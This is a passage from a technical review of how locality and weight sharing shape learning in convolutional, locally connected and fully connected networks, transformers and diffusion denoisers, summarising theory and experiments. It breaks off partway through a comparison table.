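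An FCN can't learn some of these rules unless it is enormous. One is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among the k bits is odd or even. An FCN learns equally well with its inputs in any fixed order, so ten consecutive bits are as hard to find as any other ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000, and the initial gradient is correspondingly tiny, so training stalls. This limit is computational, so even unlimited examples wouldn't remove it.

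Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also tested rows of handwritten digits, labeled by the parity of the three middle digits. The two local networks, the LCN and the CNN, did well at every row length, and the LCN clearly beat the CNN. The FCN fell to chance on rows of 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the FCN did much better than the local networks on short rows, but all three networks did badly on long rows.

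Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, also credit locality, but for a different reason. They study kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from the training outputs, using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Very wide networks behave this way if their weights barely move during training. The target adds up functions of small patches, and the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−β), where β is the scaling exponent. As long as the learner's filter is at least as wide as the target's patches, and the target isn't too smooth,

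β = α/s

where s is the number of inputs in the learner's filter and α measures how smooth the target is. If α is 1, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with a filter of three inputs and 512 times as many with a filter of nine. A fully connected learner's filter covers the whole input, so with 100 inputs it would need about 10³⁰ times as many. The size of the image doesn't appear in the formula, and building in translation invariance leaves β unchanged. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from physics, but numerical experiments agree with it.

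This is consistent with the large savings from weight sharing in the other studies. Suppose sharing makes each example worth k examples. The error then falls from n^(−β) to (kn)^(−β), but the exponent stays the same. Favero and colleagues measure the exponent at a fixed image size, where k is constant, so k doesn't affect their result. Wang and Wu, and Lahoti and colleagues, study how the number of examples needed grows with image size. Larger images have more positions that share weights, so k grows too and changes the growth rate.

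A network doesn't need shared weights to benefit from the symmetry. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) study a target made from r shifted copies of one pattern. The pattern spans the whole input, so locality plays no part. An unshared network needs about r times as many examples as a convolutional one to begin to learn the pattern. But if the unshared network trains on all r shifted copies of each example, which takes more computation per example, the difference disappears, apart from logarithmic factors. The copies leave the average gradient unchanged but reduce the gradient's random variation, so training can take larger steps. The unshared network still has all its weights, so the saving must come from using the symmetry rather than from having fewer weights.

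### An exact speed-up

Most of these results are bounds, or describe only how requirements grow. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) instead calculates the whole course of training in a simplified model. The input has P positions with D features each, like a feature map with D channels. To generate the labels, a fixed "teacher" network applies one filter at every position, wrapping around at the ends, then passes each result through a nonlinear function and adds up the outputs. The "student" networks learn to reproduce these labels by SGD, with a new example at every step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

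One student is convolutional and the other is locally connected. Both have the same receptive fields, which are at least as wide as the teacher's. When D is very large, a few summary statistics, such as the overlap between the student's filter and the teacher's, determine the error. These statistics follow differential equations whose solutions match simulations with D = 1,000.

If the features at the P positions are uncorrelated, the LCN follows exactly the same learning curve as the CNN but needs P times as many examples. With four positions, its error after 40,000 examples equals the CNN's after 10,000. In each example, the CNN's single filter gets a gradient contribution from every position, while each of the LCN's P filters gets one only from its own position. The match holds even when the learning rate is large enough for the randomness of SGD to affect the learning curve.

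Mori and Weber examine locality by giving the convolutional student a filter that is too wide. The number of examples needed is proportional to D with the right filter width and to D·log D with a wider filter. They obtained this result by solving the equations numerically and expect it to hold only for certain nonlinear functions.

The extra logarithm arises because the student can learn the teacher's filter in more than one place. If the student's filter covers three positions and the teacher's covers one, the student can copy the teacher's filter into any of the three. The random starting weights are only slightly closer to one of these solutions than to the others, and training drifts toward a compromise that is symmetric from left to right. The error then stays on a plateau. The initial imbalance between the two sides is only about 1/√D, but it grows as e^(κα), where α is the number of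 examples divided by D and κ is a constant. The imbalance becomes large when e^(κα) reaches √D, at α = ln D/(2κ). The error drops sharply only after that, as the student's filter converges to one of the places.

This penalty is mild, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the logarithm. Locality helps much more in Wang and Wu's task, where removing it multiplies the number of training examples needed by about d, because locality rules out more connections as the input grows. Mori and Weber keep the number of positions fixed, so a filter that is too wide adds only a limited number of unnecessary weights per feature.

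### When positions are correlated

Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to resemble each other. Mori and Weber study the effect by giving every pair of positions the same correlation c, and the P-fold rule no longer holds. With four positions, a correlation of 0.5 and noiseless labels, the LCN learned faster than the CNN at the same learning rate, even though it had to train four filters instead of one.

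Noisy labels give the LCN an advantage late in training as well. With a constant learning rate η, noise of variance σ² keeps disturbing the weights, so the error never reaches zero. For small learning rates it levels off near

LCN: (ησ²/π) · P/√(1 + 2T)

CNN: (ησ²/π) · [P/√(1 + 2T) + P(P − 1)c/√((1 + T)² − T²c²)]

where T is the size of the teacher's weights. The two are equal when c is zero. With six positions, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the CNN's remaining error is about 3.2 times the LCN's, and the ratio grows with the number of positions. The CNN uses the same slightly wrong filter everywhere, so correlated inputs produce correlated mistakes, which add up in the total. The LCN's filters go wrong independently of one another, and their mistakes partly cancel.

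But the two networks work best at different learning rates, so Mori and Weber fixed the length of training and gave each network the constant rate that minimised its final error. The LCN still had the lower final error when training was short and the correlation between positions was strong, but the CNN did better when training was long. The correlation above which the LCN did better rose roughly in proportion to the length of training. Whenever positions were correlated, the CNN's best learning rate was lower than the LCN's. Since the remaining error is proportional to the learning rate, the lower rate offset the CNN's greater sensitivity to noise.

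The result at equal learning rates therefore reflects that choice of rate more than the value of weight sharing over a long run. The LCN's short-run advantage is harder to dismiss because it remains after tuning. It may not carry over to photographs, where correlations between pixels fade with distance instead of being equal for every pair. The model also uses each example only once, so it omits the overfitting that can occur when a network trains repeatedly on the same images.

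### What stable training can memorise

Locality also affects what a network can memorise when it trains on the same examples more than once. Large networks can fit random labels, yet gradient descent often finds solutions that generalise, even with no penalty added to the training objective. This effect is called implicit regularisation, and one source is the size of the training steps. On a parabola with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Training therefore can't settle at a solution where the error surface curves more sharply than 2/η.

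*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) works out which functions this limit excludes in networks with one hidden layer. The limit restricts the size of the units' weights, but how tightly it restricts each unit depends on how much of the training data activates that unit. A unit that only one training example activates is hardly restricted, so it can have large weights and memorise that example's label.

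When inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, one unit can easily separate a single input from all the others, so the stability limit gives no useful guarantee of generalisation for an FCN. The units of a local network receive small patches, which cluster near the centre of their own low-dimensional space. A unit that responds to one patch therefore usually responds to many others, so the limit constrains the network more strongly.

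For patches of fixed size in a very large input, the upper bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. The bound's constants still depend on the size of the input. In experiments with synthetic data, the gap shrank much faster, as n^(−0.86) with 400 inputs, so about 2.2 times as many examples would halve it. For an FCN with only ten inputs, the gap barely shrank, as n^(−0.03).

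Weight sharing matters less in this account. Liang and colleagues use it mainly to simplify the presentation, and they prove a similar result without it. With sharing, patches from every position restrict a filter, while without it only patches from the filter's own position do.

Locality doesn't help if the patches are easy to isolate. In one example, the data are three numbers that form a point on a sphere, with two zeros inserted after each number to make nine inputs. If each patch consists of three consecutive inputs, it contains one number and two zeros, so all the patches lie on a line and are hard to isolate. If each patch instead consists of every third input, it is the same size, but one patch in each example contains all three numbers, so these patches lie on the original sphere and are easy to isolate. More generally, if every example with a non-zero label contains a patch of the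 maximum length that occurs nowhere else, a local network can memorise all the labels without breaking the stability limit.

Small patches of natural images appear to be favourable. In CIFAR-10, three directions account for 90% of the variation among 3 by 3 colour patches, which have 27 numbers each, while whole images need more than 100 directions. Liang and colleagues also measured the smallest number of other points that a flat cut can separate from the data along with a given point, and found patches much harder to isolate than whole images. When they trained two networks of equal width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, the fully connected network fitted the noise, but the convolutional network's training error levelled off near the noise level, although both were training at the edge of the same stability limit.

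## Can a network learn locality from data instead?

Since an FCN can represent any CNN, it could in principle learn local, repeated filters. Researchers have tested this by removing some or all of the built-in constraints and checking whether training restores them. Plain SGD on ordinary image datasets does not restore them. Networks recover part of the structure with different initial weights, a penalty on unnecessary weights, or data with particular statistics.

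### Releasing the constraints partway through training

Rewriting a CNN as a fully connected network leaves its outputs unchanged. For example, a 3 by 3 filter on a 4 by 4 image without padding produces four outputs. The equivalent fully connected layer has 16 × 4 = 64 weights, of which 28 are zero and the other 36 are four copies of the filter's nine weights. If training continues after the rewrite, SGD can change all 64 weights independently.

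d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, did this on CIFAR-10 with a CNN of three convolutional layers. They trained it for 150 epochs, or passes through the training set, and saved copies along the way. They then converted each copy to an FCN and trained it for another 100 epochs.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| CNN throughout | About 72% |
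| FCN with ordinary random starting weights | 55% to 57.5% |
| FCN converted from the CNN before any training | 62.5% |
| FCN converted after about 20 epochs | Higher than the CNN |
| FCN converted near the end of training | Same as the CNN |

The second and third networks have the same architecture, and neither had learned anything at the start. The gain of at least five points therefore comes from the starting weights alone.

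The best time to switch was early, after about 20 epochs. This suggests that the constraints help most at the beginning, when they lead SGD to a region of good solutions that it does not reach from an ordinary start. After that, the network mostly stays there without them. The norm of the weights outside the original windows (the square root of the sum of their squares) never exceeded 8% of the norm of all the weights, compared with about 97% in the ordinary FCN. The copies of each filter also stayed almost equal.

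The few outside weights that grew formed faint silhouettes of whole objects. They were useless by themselves but improved accuracy when combined with the local filters. So strict locality had reduced this CNN's accuracy somewhat, as expected from Wilson's argument for soft biases.

The comparison with the CNN isn't perfectly matched, because the CNN trained at a constant learning rate of 0.1 and the converted networks at 0.01. Lowering the rate can raise accuracy by itself. Networks converted near the end of training also used the lower rate and did not improve, but they had less left to learn than those converted at 20 epochs. d'Ascoli and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Adam optimiser, and with a larger CNN on CIFAR-100.

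Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, transferred a bias between networks without copying any weights. In their method, guidance, a target network learns its task while matching its internal representations, layer by layer, to those of a guide network whose weights stay fixed. An untrained CNN guide can pass on only what its architecture and random weights provide. Guidance prevented the rapid overfitting that FCNs usually show on vision tasks. The experiments also gave evidence that better starting weights for FCNs exist, which agrees with the 62.5% result above. In both studies, though, the researchers had to supply a CNN, so the FCN did not discover the structure from images alone.

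### Penalising unnecessary weights

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, used a training rule that contains no information about the layout of an image. The rule, called β-LASSO, updates each weight w in two steps:

1. w ← w − η(gradient + λ · sign(w))
2. if |w| < βλ, set w to zero

Here η is the step size. The λ term pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to compensate. The second step removes small weights, and a larger β removes more of them.

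Neyshabur started from a CNN with one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones, and built an LCN and an FCN version of it. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | SGD | 78.63% |
| FCN | β-LASSO, β = 0 | 82.45% |
| FCN | β-LASSO, β = 50 | 85.19% |
| LCN | SGD | 85.86% |
| CNN | SGD | 87.05% |

The FCN trained with β-LASSO nearly matched the LCN, and its first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the LCN's. Plain SGD had produced dense filters in which neighbouring weights were similar. With β-LASSO, the remaining weights clustered in small neighbourhoods but often skipped adjacent pixels, presumably because a pixel's immediate neighbours add little new information.

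The table also shows the effects of locality and weight sharing separately. Adding locality to the FCN raised accuracy by 7.2 points under SGD, and adding weight sharing raised it by another 1.2. In a deeper design with eight convolutional layers, the gains after 400 epochs were 21.4 and 2.7 points. Neyshabur concluded that locality provides most of the benefit. Weight sharing has a larger role in the theoretical results in the previous section. Data augmentation may explain the difference, since these networks all trained on augmented images and Waber and colleagues showed that augmentation with shifted copies can replace some of the benefit of sharing.

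β-LASSO did not try to learn weight sharing. Neyshabur's reason comes from a bound on test error that gets tighter as the description of the network gets shorter. Every zero weight shortens the description. Equal weights shorten it only if there is also a short way to state which weights are equal, as there is in a convolution. Simply encouraging weights to take similar values would not produce such a pattern.

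Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect β-LASSO itself, but image augmentation generally depends on knowing how the pixels are arranged. Neyshabur also tuned λ for each dataset and found that a stronger penalty on the first layer worked better. The network therefore learned which connections to keep, but with some help from human knowledge about images.

### Which data produce local filters

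Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found a task on which plain SGD does produce local filters. They generated 28 by 28 images by first drawing smooth random noise z from a Gaussian distribution, then computing each pixel as

x = ψ(gz)/Z(g)

The function ψ levels off at −1 and 1, and Z(g) keeps the variance at one. When the gain g is small, the images stay close to Gaussian noise, but when it is large, most pixels take one of two values, which creates patches with sharp edges. The network had to distinguish images with short-range correlations from images with longer-range ones.

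An FCN with 100 hidden units got more than 98% of these right. About half of the units each concentrated their weights in one small region, and the others developed wave patterns across the whole image. In networks with enough units, the small regions together covered the whole input, and their filters had similar shapes and closely resembled those of a CNN trained on the same task. So the network had developed locality and an approximate form of weight sharing.

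Ingrosso and Goldt then repeated the experiment with Gaussian images whose pairwise pixel correlations exactly matched those of the original images. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the local filters disappeared. Nearby pixels were still more alike than distant ones, so this similarity alone is not enough to produce locality.

A model with a single unit shows why. For small steps, and leaving out the averaging over the two classes, its weights change as

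dw/dt = a · Cw + b · ΔT(w, w, w)

where a and b are numbers that depend on the unit's current state. The matrix C contains the correlations between pairs of pixels. ΔT, the fourth-order cumulant, contains whatever the pairwise correlations leave unexplained in the average products of four pixels. It is zero for Gaussian data.

Because the correlations depend only on the distance between pixels, multiplying by C strengthens or weakens waves that extend across the whole input. With the first term alone, the weights become a combination of a few of these waves. The main components of ΔT are local bumps. If a stays fixed, doubling the weights doubles the first term and multiplies the second by eight, so a bump that becomes larger than the others can grow quickly. In simulations of larger networks, the pairwise correlations determined the early part of training, and the filters became local later.

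Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) narrowed the condition in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* by relating it to excess kurtosis. For a pixel with mean zero, this is the average of x⁴ divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for many distributions with frequent extreme values, and −2, the lowest possible value, for a pixel that is equally often −1 and 1. They derived an equation for the early training of one unit that depends on the pixel distribution through a single function. When excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative, this function rises faster than a straight line, so weights in a region where they are already large grow faster than the rest and form a bump. When excess kurtosis is sufficiently positive, the weights tend to grow into a flat or wave-like pattern.

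With images made of −1s and 1s, the equation predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs. Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, elliptical distributions always lead to waves. Some of these distributions are far from Gaussian, so "non-Gaussian" is too broad a description of the data that produce local filters. The requirement for negative kurtosis is specific to this kind of training. Independent component analysis, an older method for finding non-Gaussian combinations of the inputs, produced local filters on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66.

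These results come from artificial images, and Lufkin and colleagues leave tests on natural images to future work. The amount of data may be another reason FCNs do not become local on standard datasets. In their experiments with a fixed training set, Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels, or 100,000 examples per input value. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, or about 16 examples per input value. Ingrosso and Goldt did not show that 100,000 are necessary, but they found that the bumps in ΔT become visible only with enough examples.

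### Large networks without the bias

A network could also do well without becoming convolutional if it had enough data. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested this in *Scaling MLPs* with FCNs, which they call multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, adding modern components such as shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, their best FCN reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for an 18-layer ResNet. On ImageNet the accuracies were 31.7% and 69.7%, though the ResNet had the advantage of full-resolution images.

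They then pre-trained FCNs on about 12 million labelled images from ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned them on each task. The CIFAR-10 score rose to 94.2%, and to 95.5% when they combined predictions from several altered copies of each test image. That is above the ResNet's score, but the ResNet had no pre-training, so the comparison shows what an FCN can reach with more data, not that the architectures are equal. On ImageNet, the pre-trained FCN scored only 43.3%, or 51.5% with altered copies.

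Augmentation mattered as much as the extra images. A six-block FCN pre-trained on the 12 million images without augmentation reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. That is less than the 75.4% from CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. With augmentation during pre-training, the same design reached 91.5%. The augmentation consisted of flips, crops and blends of two images, and the first two depend on the two-dimensional layout. Much of the knowledge about images that Bachmann and colleagues left out of the architecture therefore came back in through the training set. (How performance grows with scale is the subject of a later section.)

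Vision transformers (ViTs) allow a narrower test, because they keep weight sharing and get much of their locality from cutting the image into patches. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, made every pixel its own patch and let the network learn the position vectors from scratch. Nothing in the architecture then indicates which pixels are neighbours. They compared this with patches of 2 by 2 pixels:

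| Dataset and model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet at low resolution, Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Accuracy rose in every row, so removing locality did no harm here. But single pixels make the sequence four times as long, so attention has 16 times as many pairs to compare. The gain may come from this extra computation or from the finer input. A 2 by 2 patch also has little locality to remove. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the sequence length fixed and shrank the image along with the patches, single pixels gave the worst result, because a 14 by 14 image contains so little information.

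These results are compatible with Neyshabur's conclusion that locality matters more than weight sharing, because the importance of each constraint depends on what else the network contains. His LCN does well with locality but no weight sharing. The pixel transformer shares weights and does well without locality, but it also has attention, which chooses the pixels to combine according to their content. The weights of an FCN cannot do this. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that removing both constraints from a transformer is "not yet feasible".

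Locality can also be an initial bias that training may remove. *IBiT* (Giri, 2025) multiplied the attention between each pair of patches by a learned number that started high for nearby patches and low for distant ones. After training on ImageNet, the local bias remained strong in the early layers but had weakened more in the later ones. IBiT reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for DeiT, a ViT of the same size with a training recipe designed for ImageNet alone.

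Most of that gain may not come from the local preference. Giri had also dropped CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. With CutMix in both networks, the local version scored 72.2% and his reproduction of DeiT scored 71.5%, a difference of 0.7 points. He attributes the rest of the gain to CutMix interfering with the local preference. The comparison doesn't include a DeiT trained without CutMix, which would also be needed to test that explanation.

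### Does training produce symmetry in every layer?

Accuracy can't reveal whether a network has learned that position doesn't matter. A direct test transforms the input and compares the network's responses. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, do this for very small transformations. Their method shifts the input by t, applies the network f, shifts the output back, and measures how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

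Lie derivative = d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x)] at t = 0

Here Tₜ shifts the image by t. The derivative is zero if f is equivariant. Suppose instead that f multiplies the brightness x(p) at each position p by p. Shifting the input, applying f and shifting back gives (p + t) · x(p), so the derivative is x(p), which is non-zero wherever the brightness is non-zero. A classifier's output has no positions to shift back, so the derivative measures how fast the predictions change as the input shifts.

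Gruver and colleagues applied this measure of equivariance to hundreds of pre-trained networks. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than CNNs. The researchers traced many failures of equivariance to aliasing, including aliasing in the simple nonlinear functions that almost every network uses.

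A network can give invariant predictions even if none of its layers is equivariant, since a later layer can undo what an earlier one did. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, looked for this with rotations, which convolution does not handle automatically. They trained ordinary CNNs on randomly rotated handwritten digits, and each classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. Apart from a small jump at the start, the intermediate layers did not become more equivariant during training. Invariance increased near the output, so the final layers appeared to produce it.

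High invariance alone doesn't show that a network has learned well. On unfamiliar datasets, rotating the input changed the predictions of untrained networks less than those of trained ones. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks respond weakly to any change in the input.

Bruintjes and colleagues used a more lenient measure. A network might respond to a rotated edge with a different channel, so for each channel they looked for the best match among all channels after the transformation. They trained the same small CNN on upright digits, on rotated digits with unchanged labels, and on rotated digits whose labels included the rotation. The three versions differed in rotation equivariance only in the last part of the network. On CIFAR-10, however, training with random crops raised translation equivariance in the middle layers as well as at the end.

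Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, introduced a measure that does not need to know which transformation took place. It records a layer's responses to a set of images and to transformed versions of them. It then looks for pairs of weighted sums over positions, one for each set of responses, that are as strongly correlated as possible. If the i-th pair has correlation ρᵢ and weight vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, the scores over r pairs are

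equivariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ · |cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)|

The cosine is 1 when both weight vectors point in the same direction. Suppose a shift moves the value at the first of three positions to the second. The weights (1, 0, 0) before the shift and (0, 1, 0) after it both recover that value, so ρ = 1, but their cosine is 0 because the value has moved. When Lin and colleagues transformed a layer's responses directly as a test, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score fell sharply. Random responses scored near zero on both.

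This is a weaker requirement than the equivariance defined earlier in the report, because any linear rearrangement of positions counts, even one that does not match the transformation of the image. That helps to explain why the studies disagree about augmentation:

| Study | What has to match after the transformation | Effect of training on transformed images |
|---|---|---|
| Kvinge and colleagues | The same channel, rotated | Almost no gain in intermediate layers for rotation |
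| Bruintjes and colleagues | Any channel, transformed | Gain in middle layers for shifts, but not for rotations |
| Lin and colleagues | Any linear rearrangement of positions | Gain in deep layers for small combined shifts, rotations and changes of size |

In the study by Lin and colleagues, augmentation raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 from 0.45 to about 0.62. It also raised invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. The deep layers therefore preserved more of the spatial information, which a network with invariance only at the output would not need to do. But this does not show that the layers rotate their feature maps when the image rotates, and the two stricter measures gave little evidence that training teaches them to.

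In the ResNet, both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 epochs. This early timing resembles the result of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

Architectures also differ more in equivariance inside the network than at the output. In ImageNet-trained networks, Lin and colleagues found that equivariance fell from 0.94 in the early layers of a 101-layer ResNet to 0.51 at the end. A ViT started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, close to the ResNet. The ViT's invariance score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.14 at the end of the ResNet. For rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, Bruintjes and colleagues found that a ViT had less equivariance than CNNs in its intermediate layers but the most of any tested network after global pooling. Output measurements alone, on which transformers can do better than CNNs, are therefore a poor guide to which network preserves the symmetry from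 layer to layer.

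## Does locality explain why image generators produce new images?

Fully connected classifiers do not become local when they train on ordinary photographs, but many image generators behave locally even when nothing in their architecture requires it. Researchers disagree about why. The dispute matters because locality may also explain how image generators make images that are not in their training sets.

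Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, anywhere from a trace to enough to hide it completely. A network called the denoiser learns to predict the original image from the noisy one with the smallest squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts a clean image, moves a small step toward that prediction, and repeats this until the noise level reaches zero.

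This training objective has an exact solution. For a noisy image z with noise variance σ² and training images x₁ to x_N, the best prediction is

D(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights add up to 1, and ‖z − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences. If this sum is 2 smaller for image A than for image B, A's weight is 2.7 times B's when σ² is 1, but about 22,000 times B's when σ² is 0.1. Each step toward A also increases A's weight for the next step, so generation ends with a copy of one training image. A denoiser that fitted its objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce the training set, so models that produce new images must depart from the optimum in some useful way.

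### Patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this useful failure to the two assumptions of a convolutional layer. They work out the best denoiser that obeys one or both of them:

1. With translation equivariance alone, every shifted copy of a training image counts as a training image. The model can generate only shifted copies.
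2. With locality alone, the prediction for each pixel depends on a small window around it, which the denoiser compares with the same window in every training image. Distant parts of the picture can now come from different training images, but each part must keep its original position.
3. With both, a window can match a training patch from any position.

In the third case, the prediction for pixel q is

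D(z)[q] = Σ wₚ · centre(p), with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖z_q − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here z_q is the window of the noisy image around q, and the sum covers every patch p of that size in every training image. This is the memorising formula with patches in place of whole images. Each window still converges on a training patch, but different windows converge on different patches. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if generation converges, each pixel ends with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

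Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a 3 by 3 window. The rule then requires each pixel to have the majority colour of its own window. Suppose a 32-pixel-wide image is made of vertical stripes two pixels wide, each black or white. Every window then has at least six of its nine pixels in the centre's colour, so the image is valid. The 16 stripes alone give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 valid images, only two of which are training images.

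### How well the formula predicts trained networks

The window's width is the only quantity the theory doesn't supply. Kamb and Ganguli calibrated it to trained networks at each noise level and found that it starts wide and shrinks to less than about five pixels late in generation. They also adjusted the formula for zero padding, so that a window overlapping the border matches only training patches with the same overlap.

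They then gave the formula and each trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images. The measure was r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and can fall below zero for a very bad one. These are the median values for networks without attention:

| Dataset | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
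| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces, 32 by 32 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. Its CelebA result comes from the version of the formula without equivariance, which fitted better. Facial features appear in similar places across that dataset, and the U-Net can use the image borders to work out position everywhere because its receptive field covers the whole image. The ResNet's is at most 17 pixels wide.

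The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the windows are too small for one part of the picture to depend on how many legs have formed elsewhere.

Agreement was weaker for a U-Net with attention layers, which are not local. On CIFAR-10 the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorising formula. The network often seemed to turn part of the mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background around it.

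Predicting individual images without training a network is strong evidence that convolutional generators work as local denoisers. It is weaker evidence that convolution makes them local, because a U-Net whose receptive field covers the whole image doesn't have to use a five-pixel window. The theory doesn't explain the window's width, which comes from the trained network.

### Deriving the window from pixel correlations

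*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the window from the training images. The derivation starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser whose output is a weighted sum of the input pixels.

Suppose two pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the noise variance is 1, the best estimate of the first pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. If the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The neighbour adds little at the lower noise level because the pixel's own noisy value is already reliable. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at any noise level.

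For a whole image, and leaving out a scaling factor, the filter is

W = U · diag(λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²)) · Uᵀ

The columns of U are the dataset's principal components, uncorrelated patterns of variation, and λᵢ² is the variance of the images along the i-th pattern. The filter keeps patterns that vary much more than the noise and suppresses the rest. Each row of W is the sensitivity field of one output pixel, which gives the influence of every input pixel on it. In varied photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the field is a compact blob that shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure this behaviour, but here it follows from a formula that contains nothing about a network's architecture.

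Lukoianov and colleagues then trained a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10. The model's attention layers connect every patch with every other, yet its sensitivity fields at the centre pixel looked much like those of a U-Net and of the Wiener filter across a range of noise levels. The comparison was made by eye and at one pixel, so it doesn't measure how close the resemblance is. Consistent with this, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* reports that diffusion models with different designs tend to produce similar images after training on the same data.

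On centred photographs of faces, the fields of a convolutional U-Net were no longer compact. They followed correlations between distant features, such as the two eyes, and their shape depended on the pixel's position.

### A hidden letter W

The experiment that best separates the two accounts changes the data while keeping the architecture fixed. Lukoianov and colleagues added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, at a strength γ of 0.1 or 0.5. They trained a U-Net from scratch on each altered dataset. The sensitivity fields took the shape of the W once the noise was weak enough for the letter to stand out. If convolution caused the locality, the fields should have stayed compact.

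All the pixels in the W receive the same added colour, so the best way to estimate it at one of them is to average over the whole letter. If the W covers m pixels, the Wiener filter keeps this fraction of the pattern:

γ²m / (γ²m + 3σ²)

With γ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1, the fraction is 0.03 for a single pixel and 0.77 for a letter of 100 pixels.

This is good evidence that correlations in the data determine the shape of the sensitivity field in a U-Net that can use the whole image. The architecture can still limit that shape. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet has a 17-pixel receptive field, so it could not learn a W-shaped sensitivity field larger than that.

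But the data can't be the whole explanation, because the same training set also determines the memorising denoiser, which fits the objective better than the Wiener filter does. The Wiener filter is optimal only among linear denoisers, and training doesn't restrict a deep network to being linear. Something must lead the network to learn broad correlations before individual images. Lukoianov and colleagues show that, given an unfamiliar image with a little noise, a trained network keeps the image's coarse structure, while the memorising denoiser replaces the image with the nearest training image. The two accounts agree that locality helps produce new images but disagree about where the locality comes from.

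### Comparing the formulas

Lukoianov and colleagues also used the Wiener filter to choose which pixels a patch formula should compare. On CIFAR-10 their formula reached an r² of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the plain Wiener filter and 0.30 for their implementation of Kamb and Ganguli's method. The 0.30 isn't comparable with the 0.90 in the original paper because the networks and set-ups differ. The new formula also has an adjustable threshold for how much influence a pixel needs to be included. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, changing the threshold moved r² between 0.40 and 0.77.

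Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, put the rival formulas into a common framework. Each one averages training images, and they differ in which input pixels they compare, how they combine the averages into an output, and which images they include. Kamb and Ganguli's equivariant formula compares square windows and includes shifted patches. The formula of Lukoianov and colleagues compares pixels chosen from correlations and includes no shifts. Niedoba and colleagues implemented both again and compared the results with one trained network on CIFAR-10:

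| Denoiser | r² | Mean squared error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising formula | −0.14 | 17.90 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local only | 0.58 | 7.17 |
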